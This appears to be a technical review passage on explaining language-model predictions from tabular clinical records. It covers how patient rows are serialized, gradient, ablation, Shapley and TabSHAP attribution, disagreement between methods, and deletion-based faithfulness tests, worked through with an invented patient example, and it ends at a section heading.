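# Interpreting Language Models on Tabular Clinical Data with Sparse Autoencoder Features and Learned Attribution Methods

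## Patient tables, language models and what an explanation must answer

Hospitals store much of their patient data in tables with fixed fields for laboratory values, test scores, diagnosis codes, drug orders and demographics. Researchers have long used these tables to estimate risks, such as the chance that a patient will die in hospital or return within a month. More recently, they have given the tables to language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text by predicting the next word or a missing one. These models can be accurate, but they calculate with millions or billions of numbers set by training, so a doctor who receives a risk estimate of 30% cannot see the reason for it.

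Two approaches try to provide an explanation. Attribution methods score how much each part of the record contributed to one prediction. Sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained on a model's internal numbers, split those numbers into patterns that a person may be able to name. Research applying either approach to clinical tables is new, much of it from 2026, and uses only a few datasets. What an explanation can cover depends first on how the table is presented to the language model.

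### One patient in three forms

Consider an invented hospital patient with four entries in the table:

| Column | Value |
|---|---|
| Age | 74 years |
| Troponin T | 0.42 ng/mL |
| Creatinine | 1.8 mg/dL |
| Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) | 19 out of 30 |

Troponin leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle, and this value is far above normal. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly; a value of 1.8 is moderately high. The MoCA is a short test of memory, attention and language, and a score of 19 suggests some impairment. The task is to estimate the probability that the patient will die during this hospital stay.

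A field is one column with its value, such as "age: 74". Many papers call this a feature, but interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean a pattern inside the model.

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text often shorter than a word. Serialization turns a table row into text, or directly into tokens, that the model can process. Researchers do this in three ways.

One is to write the row as sentences and give them to a fine-tuned encoder. An encoder takes in a whole text at once and produces numbers from which a classifier makes its prediction; fine-tuning means training it further on labelled cases. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, did this with data on cognitive decline. They replaced each column name with its description from the dataset's dictionary and each code with its meaning, so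 that an entry of 0 under "sex" became "The patient's sex is: male". They then fine-tuned an encoder called ModernBERT on the result. The invented patient would look like this:

```
The patient's age is: 74. The patient's troponin T in ng/mL is: 0.42.
The patient's creatinine in mg/dL is: 1.8. The patient's MoCA score is: 19.
```

Another way is to put the row inside a prompt to a general-purpose model, the kind that also writes essays and code:

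```
Will this patient die during the hospital stay? Answer yes or no.
age:74 troponin_t:0.42 creatinine:1.8 moca:19
```

The compact "key:value" style follows *TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026), which fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on rows of this kind. A general model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so the risk has to be calculated from these probabilities. *TabSHAP* takes the ten most likely tokens, adds up the probabilities of the variants of "yes" (with or without a capital or a leading space), does the same for "no", and divides each sum by the total of the two. If the variants of "yes" have a total probability of 0.24 and the variants of "no" have 0.56, the risk is 0.24 / 0.80, or 30%.

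Small choices in serialization matter more than they seem to. Chaudhary and colleagues convert numbers to integers to save tokens. That rule would change this patient's troponin to 0, removing the sign of heart damage from the model's input, and no explanation method applied afterwards could recover it.

The last way leaves ordinary language behind. A coded-record model is a transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) trained on sequences of clinical codes and binned measurements as if they were words:

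```
AGE:Q4  LAB:TROPONIN_T:Q5  LAB:CREATININE:Q5  TEST:MOCA:Q2
```

Here Q5 marks the highest fifth of values for that test. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, study a model of this type, FlatASCEND, which has a vocabulary of 239 tokens for intensive-care data. Other teams use ten bins. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), the token LAB-RES//so2_arterial_Q0 stands for an arterial oxygen saturation in the lowest tenth. Binning can erase large differences, since a troponin of 0.42 and one of 4.2 could both fall in the top bin and become the same token.

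Whether the name and value share a token also matters. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, trained otherwise matched models on records from a children's hospital, some with one joint token per event and some with separate tokens for the code and the binned value. Joint tokens gave better predictions on 73 of 74 tasks and needed 39.5% less computation in pretraining. With separate tokens, the model has to learn from limited data that "top bin" after troponin means something different from "top bin" after sodium. Separate tokens also give an explanation two scores that someone has to combine, whereas a joint token gets a single score.

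A fixed vocabulary can also exclude data entirely. If it has no token for the MoCA, the model never receives the score. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, encountered this problem when they applied CLMBR-T-Base, a coded-record model from Stanford, to the UK Biobank, a large British cohort. They could map 7,969 of the 50,702 codes in the British data, or 16%, to codes in the model's vocabulary.

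### Tokens, layers and activations

In the two text forms, a field spreads over several tokens. Chaudhary and colleagues count four for "Age: 50". Mamalakis and colleagues estimate 4 to 38 tokens per field in their sentences, the longest being a question about managing money. A method that scores tokens therefore has to add up or group those scores to explain the role of a field.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector using information from other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. FlatASCEND has eight layers and 384 numbers in each activation, while ModernBERT has 22 layers. After a few layers, the activation for "0.42" can also carry information about the patient's age and kidneys.

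This mixing makes activations hard to read, because no single number can be labelled "kidney function". *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes how a concept such as "heart failure" is spread over many of the numbers, while each number helps represent many concepts.

### The datasets

The same six collections come up again and again.

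- MIMIC-III holds intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, from 2001 to 2012, and has long served as a public benchmark.
- MIMIC-IV is its successor from the same hospital, with emergency and general admissions as well as intensive care; version 3.1 covers about 365,000 patients.
- eICU-CRD has about 200,000 intensive-care stays from 208 US hospitals, which makes it a natural test of whether a result travels.
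- INSPECT has about 19,000 patients from a single site, and Sainsbury and colleagues use it as their outpatient cohort.
- ADNI, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, began in 2003; Mamalakis and colleagues drew 2,791 participants from it, of whom 1,143 were controls and the rest had early or late mild cognitive impairment.
- BrainLAT comes from several Latin American countries, and after filtering gave the same team 101 controls, 109 people with frontotemporal dementia and 118 with Alzheimer's disease.

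The label "AD" is easy to misread in the tables of Mamalakis and colleagues, because on ADNI data it means mild cognitive impairment. They say that the label is a notational convenience and carries no clinical diagnosis.

### Why use a language model when trees do well

Gradient-boosted trees are the standard tool for tables. The method builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. XGBoost is the best-known implementation. According to *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026), boosted trees do well on clinical tables because they capture non-linear interactions between fields and handle missing values without special treatment. *ClinicRealm* (2024) reports that conventional models perform strongly on structured records when training data is plentiful.

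Hegselmann and colleagues offer a fair comparison of a language model with boosted trees. They serialized the records of 6,739 patients in a Stanford benchmark, had the language model turn each record into a vector, and trained a simple classifier on the vectors for 15 prediction tasks. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The language model averaged 0.769. Boosted trees, which received counts of each code along with values and timing, averaged 0.777. The confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, so the language model at best tied with boosted trees while requiring far more computation.

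In the smallest training setting, however, with only a handful of labelled examples, the language model did significantly better than the trees on eight of the 15 tasks and worse on none. With all the data, it was better on two and worse on three. Scarce labels are one good reason to use a language model. Portability is another, because a model that reads "serum creatinine" does not depend on which code a hospital uses for it.

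Both reasons depend on the model getting useful information from the words. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, tested whether it does on MIMIC-IV. Their method, tEHR, writes each event as a short description with its value and the time since the previous event. It first trains the open model Mistral-7B to predict the next token in unlabelled patient histories. It then adds a special token at the end of each history and trains a linear classifier on that token's activation while fine-tuning the model. The table gives AUROC on the four tasks, averaged over three runs.

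| Model or change | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | Hospital readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on code counts | 0.817 | 0.713 | 0.868 | 0.742 |
| Transformer trained on codes | 0.866 | 0.773 | 0.911 | 0.765 |
| Mistral-7B, prompt only | 0.559 | 0.539 | 0.627 | 0.528 |
| tEHR with Mistral-7B | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.775 |
| tEHR, names hashed | 0.766 | 0.702 | 0.873 | 0.736 |
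| tEHR, names scrambled | 0.791 | 0.705 | 0.869 | 0.728 |
| tEHR, numerical values removed | 0.851 | 0.759 | 0.913 | 0.752 |

tEHR had more information than the XGBoost baseline, which may explain part of its apparently large lead. The baseline counts how often each code occurs and receives neither measured values nor the order of events. For the invented patient, its input would show that troponin was measured once, but not the result. Removing the values from tEHR lowers its score for predicting death in intensive care by 0.036, about half of its 0.070 lead over XGBoost on that task. Hegselmann and colleagues also found that their own tree baseline improved substantially when given values and timing. It is not yet known how much of tEHR's lead would remain against trees with the same information.

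The two experiments on names are more informative. In the hashed version, Gupta and colleagues replaced each clinical name with a meaningless identifier, so the troponin entry might read "c4819: 0.4". The identifiers were consistent, so the model could still recognise a repeated test. In the scrambled version, they swapped names among events of the same type within a patient's record, so the troponin result might appear under "creatinine". Both changes reduced performance on every task. With hashed names, the seven-billion-parameter model fell below XGBoost on three of the four tasks.

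So tEHR does depend on what the words mean, but good prediction doesn't require them. The transformer trained directly on codes, without clinical names, still reaches 0.866 on death in intensive care, only 0.021 below tEHR. When Gupta and colleagues gave Mistral-7B new code tokens in place of the descriptions, it reached only 0.772. Plausibly, a model trained on words performs poorly without them, whereas a model trained on codes learns substitutes from which events occur together.

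Prompting alone did little better than guessing, though the study used Mistral-7B, a small model from 2024, and did not try a current frontier model. Predicting from text is also slow, with tEHR taking 301 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 8.8 for the code-based transformer and 0.21 for XGBoost.

The hashed-name result implies that such a model uses information from both the tokens for "troponin" and the tokens for "0.42", so an explanation that scores only the number would misstate what the field contributed.

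### Three questions and three standards

If the model gives the invented patient a 30% risk of death, the attending doctor will probably ask which fields raised the estimate. Attribution answers this question about a single prediction by giving each of the four fields a score.

An engineer checking the model before the hospital adopts it may care more about which concepts the model represents. For example, the engineer may want to know whether some pattern in the activations stands for heart damage and responds to both a troponin result and a diagnosis of infarction. Sainsbury and colleagues note that the usual methods answer "which inputs mattered" but leave open "what concepts has the model learned". A common tool for studying this second question is the probe, a simple model trained to predict some quantity from activations. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar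 (2026) used probes on TabPFN, which is a transformer built for tables, not a language model. They gave it data generated by the rule z = a·b + c and could read the product a·b from its middle layers, although that product appeared nowhere in the table. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it takes a further experiment to find out whether the model uses it.

Neither answer necessarily helps anyone. The doctor might learn that troponin drove the score and do what they would have done anyway.

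These questions call for different standards. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output, and plausibility is how well it matches what an expert would expect. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) set out this distinction in a form that later work has largely kept, and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For the invented patient, an explanation that ranks troponin first and creatinine second would satisfy most cardiologists. Yet the model might have relied mainly on the presence of a MoCA score, because staff rarely give a cognitive test to someone who is close to death. The cardiologist would then trust the model for the wrong reason, and the error would show up only in a hospital with different testing habits.

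Asking the model to explain itself in words does not solve this problem. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the training of large language models favours explanations that sound right over accurate ones, and that most evaluations have checked only whether the explanations sound right.

An explanation is useful if people do something better with it than without it, such as catching a wrong prediction or finding a fault in the model. A faithful explanation can fail this test, and it can also accurately describe a bad model. Metzger and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoder features in medicine can suggest how a model might be failing but do not establish that its recommendation is correct or safe.

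The three standards differ in how easy they are to check. Plausibility depends on the user, and researchers can measure it by asking users, as *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) points out. Usefulness takes more effort to check, but a trial can compare decisions made with and without the explanation. Faithfulness has no direct test, because nobody can observe a model's decision process and compare the explanation with it. Researchers instead rely on proxies, such as deleting the fields that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because these proxies rest on different assumptions, and conclusions drawn from them can vary across tasks and models.

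## Standard attribution applied to a serialized patient record

Standard attribution methods need no training. Some calculate how the output responds to tiny changes in values inside the model. Others remove parts of the record and rerun the model.

### Methods that use gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one number changes slightly. Words are not numbers, so these methods work on a token's embedding (the vector that represents it before the first layer) or on its activation at a later layer. If f is the output, such as the risk of death, and a_i is one number in an activation, then gradient times activation gives that number the score

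$$\phi_i = a_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}$$

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) scores each token by adding up these products over all the numbers in its embedding. The sum keeps its sign, so it shows whether the token raised or lowered the output.

Gradient times input requires the least computation of the standard methods, with one forward and one backward pass through the model. It takes the slope at the patient's actual values and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way down to zero. This assumption fails when the output levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is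 zero, so the input gets a score of zero even though it accounts for the entire output. If a model's risk estimate levelled off at high troponin, the method would make the same error for the patients with the worst heart damage.

The score can also be far too large, as Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?* Suppose an internal number adds to the output only the amount by which it exceeds 1. At 1.01 it adds 0.01 to the output, but the slope there is 1, so its score is 1.01.

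Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, avoids both errors by using slopes from more than one point. It needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, averages the slopes along the way and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

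Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5% of the true value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. Each point requires another forward and backward pass. The scores have to add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the patient and the baseline, a property called completeness. If the sum doesn't match this difference, users need more points.

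The main weakness of this method is the choice of baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no real input. With that baseline, the score for troponin covers everything about the entry, including the fact that someone ordered the test. If the baseline is instead the same record with a normal troponin of 0.01, the score covers only the abnormal result. Both baselines are reasonable, but they can give different scores.

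Layer conductance extends integrated gradients to the inside of the model. For a number y in a hidden layer, Dhamdhere and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The product inside the integral combines how strongly input i moves y with how strongly y moves the output. The sum is the part of the prediction that passes through y, and within one layer these parts add up to the same total as integrated gradients. Like integrated gradients, the method depends on a baseline. The original implementation scaled poorly, so Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that the same quantity can be computed by tracking y itself along the path, without a separate derivative for every input.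 *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) uses this shortcut with Captum, a common attribution library.

Conductance scores a network's internal numbers, so a doctor can't interpret the scores until someone knows what those numbers represent. Whether it outperforms gradient times activation, which takes less compute, depends on the test. In an image network, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern) one at a time and recorded how far the output fell. These falls had a correlation of 0.92 with gradient times activation, 0.79 with conductance, and 0.07 with the size of the activation alone. They warn that this test favours gradient times activation, because removing filters one at a time resembles taking a gradient. When they trained image classifiers on the five filters that each method ranked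 highest, conductance gave the highest accuracy, at 69%, compared with 57% for gradient times activation.

### Ablation and Shapley values

Ablation removes one part of the input, runs the model again and takes the difference:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$$

Ablation needs one extra run per field and no access to the model's internals. The order of subtraction varies. Mamalakis and colleagues subtract the original output from the ablated one, so a negative score marks something that raised the output. Ablation also misses redundancy. If creatinine and urea both indicate failing kidneys, removing either one alone may barely change the output, and both will look unimportant.

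The opposite problem appears when fields reinforce one another. Take a model that reads only age, troponin and creatinine, and suppose it gives these risks of death when some of the fields are missing:

| Fields in the record | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Age | 0.15 |
| Troponin | 0.30 |
| Creatinine | 0.12 |
| Age and troponin | 0.40 |
| Age and creatinine | 0.20 |
| Troponin and creatinine | 0.45 |
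| All three | 0.60 |

Removing age from the full record lowers the predicted risk by 0.15, removing troponin lowers it by 0.40, and removing creatinine lowers it by 0.20. These drops add up to 0.75, but the three fields together raise the risk by only 0.50. The sum is larger because a field's effect depends on what else is in the record. Creatinine, for example, raises the risk by 0.02 when added to an empty record and by 0.20 when the other two fields are already present.

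Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, write the value of field i as

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{r}\left[v(B_i^r \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i^r)\right]$$

M is the number of fields, r runs over every order in which the fields can enter the record, B is the set of fields that entered before field i, and v is the model's output for a partial record. With three fields there are six orders. Each row below starts from an empty record and shows how much each field adds to the output as it enters.

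| Order of entry | Age | Troponin | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, troponin, creatinine | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Age, creatinine, troponin | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Troponin, age, creatinine | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Troponin, creatinine, age | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Creatinine, age, troponin | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Creatinine, troponin, age | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.097 | 0.297 | 0.107 |

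Every row adds up to 0.50, a property called efficiency, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. Lundberg and Lee combine efficiency with two other conditions. Symmetry requires equal scores for fields that contribute equally. Monotonicity requires that if a field always adds at least as much in one model as in another, it also scores at least as high there. Only Shapley values satisfy all three. The conditions guarantee a consistent way to divide up the prediction, but not a description of the steps the model took to reach it.

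An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of fields. Three fields take eight runs, but 20 take more than a million. Software therefore estimates the values, either by sampling some of the orders or by fitting a weighted linear regression to the outputs for a sample of partial records. The regression version is called KernelSHAP, and SHAP is the usual name for the whole family. LIME, an older method, fits a similar regression with weights chosen by rule of thumb. In one decision tree, Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's weights reversed the direction of some estimated effects. Gradient SHAP is an approximation that takes less computation. It averages gradients over several noisy baselines and assumes that the inputs are independent and their effects add up.

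Even estimating the scores takes a long time for a hospital's worth of patients. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu et al., 2026) tested six methods on three neural networks and three prediction tasks from MIMIC-IV. It estimated that explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality task would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 with LIME. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME. In tests that removed inputs and measured how the prediction changed, it also did better than LIME in all nine pairings of model and task, and better than KernelSHAP in seven. LIME did worse than random scores in three. These networks were trained on diagnosis codes and laboratory events; a language model with billions of parameters would need more computation for each run. Trained explainers such as FastSHAP avoid most of this computation by learning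 to output the scores directly.

Ablation and Shapley values also need a rule for what the model receives in place of a field they remove. If software fills the gap with data from other patients, it can create a record that combines one patient's age with another's kidney results. If it leaves the field out, the model may never have seen such an incomplete record in training. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such unfamiliar combinations would distort Shapley scores.

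### Why token scores suit tables badly

All these methods can score single tokens, which is often good enough for ordinary prose because deleting a word usually makes a sentence only slightly worse. But deleting part of a number in a patient record produces a different number, so the score reflects how the model responds to a different patient. Chaudhary and colleagues give the example of "Age: 50", which becomes "Age: 0" without the 5. Similarly, if the tokenizer splits a high troponin value of 0.42 into "0", "." and "42", removing the first two tokens leaves an impossible value of 42.

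Gradient methods avoid this problem because they delete nothing. With integrated gradients, a field's token scores can be summed because they are parts of one total. Summing ablation scores may count the same loss twice, for example when "tropon" and "in" are removed separately. Shapley values for tokens add up to the right total for the record, but the sum over one field's tokens generally differs from the value the field would get as a single unit. Averaging instead of summing penalises fields with long names.

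### TabSHAP

Chaudhary and colleagues designed *TabSHAP* to address this problem. It omits each "key:value" entry as a unit and leaves the instructions in the prompt unchanged, so the model receives a shorter record containing only genuine values.

Adding up the probabilities of the variants of "yes" and of "no" helps here too. Otherwise, a field would seem to matter even if removing it only shifted probability from "yes" to "Yes".

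*TabSHAP* then measures how far the model's answer moves when fields are missing. It does this with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions by averaging them and measuring how far each lies from the average:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \quad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2 for distributions with no overlap. A partial record S gets the value v(S) = 1 − JSD/ln 2, where JSD compares the model's answer distributions for S and for the full record.

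Chaudhary and colleagues prefer the divergence to a simple change in probability because it covers every possible answer at once. This is an advantage when there are three or more possible diagnoses. With a yes-or-no outcome, the probability of "yes" determines that of "no", so the divergence adds no information. It also loses the direction of the effect, because it is positive whether the removed field raised or lowered the risk.

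In its last step, *TabSHAP* approximates Shapley values. It tests the record with each field removed in turn, then adds random combinations of fields up to a total of 800, about a tenth of the 8,191 non-empty combinations possible with 13 fields. For each field, it subtracts the average v of the combinations without the field from the average v of those with it. It then shifts the scores so that the lowest is zero and rescales them to add up to 1. Chaudhary and colleagues call the result a proxy for Shapley values because it lacks the weighting in the exact formula.

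*TabSHAP*'s scores differ from Shapley values even in the three-field example. If its procedure uses all seven non-empty combinations, troponin scores 0.93, age 0.07 and creatinine exactly 0, although creatinine has a higher Shapley value than age. Jensen-Shannon divergence gives less weight to changes close to the full prediction, where creatinine has most of its effect. The final shift then sets the lowest score to zero, so creatinine's score of 0 does not mean that it had no effect on the model's prediction.

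Chaudhary and colleagues tested *TabSHAP* on two public tables. One has 1,025 rows with 13 fields for predicting heart disease, and the other has 48,842 people with 14 fields for predicting an income above $50,000. They deleted fields in order of score, highest first, and plotted the model's confidence in its original answer as a deletion curve. On both tables, confidence fell faster than when they deleted fields at random or in order of importance to an XGBoost model. They report the curves but no summary numbers.

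Neither comparison is demanding, because random order is a minimum standard and the XGBoost ranking explains a different model. On the income data, the two models' rankings had a correlation of about 0.65, with the language model giving more weight to descriptive fields such as occupation and XGBoost to numbers such as weekly hours. A perfect explanation of XGBoost could therefore fail as an explanation of the language model. *TabSHAP* also has an advantage because the test removes fields the same way it does. The results are good evidence that *TabSHAP* finds influential fields, but they don't show whether it improves on plain ablation of whole fields, which would take 13 extra runs per patient instead of about 800.

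### Comparing models' own statements with Shapley values

Asking the language model which fields matter would take much less computation. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) checked such answers against Shapley values. It used financial rather than clinical data, covering bankruptcies of Polish companies, loan repayments, and the expiry of professional licences in Hong Kong.

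The researchers gave four open models the name of a field and the prediction task, and asked each model whether the field's effect would be positive, neutral or negative. They also had the models predict outcomes for 250 rows from each of three datasets, and estimated Shapley values for those predictions. They counted a field's effect as positive if the correlation between its values and its Shapley values was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. The table shows how often the stated and calculated effects matched and how well each model predicted outcomes, averaged over the three datasets.

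| Model | Agreement, answer only | Agreement, answer with a reason | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% | 0.526 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% | 0.551 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 28.9% | 37.2% | 0.614 |

Every model's average across the three tables was higher when it was asked for a reason, but the tables have only 47 fields in total. Llama matched on 21 of them with and without the request, and its average rose only because the tables have different numbers of fields.

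The study shows that a model's general statements about a field are a poor guide to how that field affects its predictions. It does not measure how well models explain individual predictions, because no model explained its prediction for a particular company. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models respond to the everyday associations of words like "cash" and "profit". A clinical model could do the same with "age" or "cancer".

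The Shapley values are an imperfect standard for comparison here too. These models predicted only a little better than chance, so the values partly describe noise. A field that raises risk at both extremes could also count as neutral. The values required a lot of computation, about 440 model runs for one row of the loan data and about 1.32 million for the whole study.

### When the methods disagree

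Two attribution methods applied to the same prediction are likely to give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they often encountered this. The researchers then compared six methods on several models and datasets. For a neural network that predicted criminal risk scores from seven fields, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for at least some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with 20 fields, and stronger still on news text, where most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words at the same rank. If disagreement grows because there are more inputs to score, scoring a patient record by token instead of by field will make it worse.

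Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues found similar disagreement in a language model that sorts medical abstracts by disease. They compared the 20 highest-scoring tokens from each of five methods using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either. The average was 0.27, or eight to nine shared tokens out of 20, and the lowest was 0.036. They also report that methods agree more in categories where the model is more accurate. That pattern rests on one abstract per category, and the input was prose, so it is only weak evidence about patient tables.

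Results from clinical tables vary widely, at least for conventional models.

- *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports a rank correlation of at most 0.11 among SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one field across all patients and measures the loss of accuracy.
- In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five fields, depending on the model and the stage of disease.
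- *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* found the same top three for both methods: the heart's pumping function, diabetes and age.

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy over a whole dataset depends on a feature, so it need not match that feature's score for one patient. Krishna and colleagues found that on tabular data, integrated gradients agreed with gradient times input but consistently disagreed with plain gradients. A plain gradient estimates the effect of one more unit of troponin on the prediction, whereas the other two estimate the effect of the patient's measured troponin level.

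Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline and are computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients assigns the entire output to the input of 1, because it is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values assign half to each input, because the output is zero if either is at its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, and formal conditions have not settled it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have found counterexamples to the original claims that only integrated gradients meets certain conditions. They give four new sets of conditions that only integrated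 gradients meets, but someone who prefers Shapley's conditions will still get Shapley values. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that no single attribution method can be faithful to every model.

Whether attribution methods agree or disagree is therefore weak evidence of whether any particular one is right. Agreement is especially weak evidence when the methods are as closely related as gradient times input and integrated gradients. Users seem to have little basis for choosing between methods. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose. They favoured KernelSHAP about two thirds of the time.

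A score is safe to use when the reader knows which comparison produced it. In the three-field example, troponin ranks first under ablation, Shapley values and *TabSHAP*'s procedure, so a doctor can reasonably conclude that it had the most influence on this estimate. The scores describe only the model, so they do not show that troponin is the cause of the patient's danger. Creatinine ranks second under ablation and Shapley values, but age ranks second under *TabSHAP*. The doctor can still rely on the results of the individual runs, in which the model's estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.40 without creatinine and to 0.45 without age.

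## How faithfulness and stability are measured

Researchers would usually choose between the Shapley and *TabSHAP* rankings of the three fields by deleting the top-ranked fields in each and measuring how much the prediction changes.

### Deletion tests

Two common scores come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks that includes human reasons for each answer. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the model loses the k highest-ranked fields. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the model receives only those fields. If R_k is the set of the top k fields, then

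$$\mathrm{comp}_k = f(x) - f(x \setminus R_k), \qquad \mathrm{suff}_k = f(x) - f(R_k)$$

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because the deleted fields mattered, and sufficiency near zero, because the top fields alone almost reproduce the prediction.

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) reduces a deletion curve, like those used to test *TabSHAP*, to one number, the average fall over K deletions:

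$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{comp}_k$$

The model's outputs for partial records, given earlier, are enough to draw the curve for two of the rankings.

| Fields deleted | Left under the Shapley ranking | Risk | Left under *TabSHAP*'s ranking | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All three | 0.60 | All three | 0.60 |
| 1 | Age, creatinine | 0.20 | Age, creatinine | 0.20 |
| 2 | Age | 0.15 | Creatinine | 0.12 |
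| 3 | None | 0.10 | None | 0.10 |

Under the Shapley ranking, the risk falls by 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, which gives an AOPC of 0.45, compared with 0.46 for *TabSHAP*'s ranking. Some versions of the formula also count the starting point, where nothing has changed, and divide by K + 1. The Shapley ranking would then score 0.34 for the same curve, so AOPC values from different papers may not be comparable.

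The Shapley ranking does better on sufficiency. Given only the top two fields, the model estimates a risk of 0.45 under the Shapley ranking (troponin and creatinine) and 0.40 under *TabSHAP*'s (troponin and age). The full prediction is 0.60, so the Shapley estimate is closer. The two tests give different results because creatinine has most of its effect in combination with troponin, while age has more effect alone. A deletion test removes troponin first, so it then measures only the effects that age and creatinine have without troponin.

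An AOPC also depends on the model. In the three-field example, it ranges from 0.32 for the worst deletion order to 0.46 for the best. Suppose a second model gives a risk of 0.60 if it receives at least one field and 0.10 if it receives none. Every order then scores 0.17, because the risk doesn't change until the last field is deleted. Scores of 0.45 for the first model and 0.17 for the second therefore don't show that the second has worse explanations, since no ranking could have raised its score.

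*Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to demonstrate this problem and argues that it undermines comparisons between models in many influential studies. It proposes rescaling each score relative to the lowest and highest values possible for that model. The Shapley ranking would then score 0.93 out of 1. The paper acknowledges that finding those limits takes a lot of computation.

### What takes the place of a deleted field

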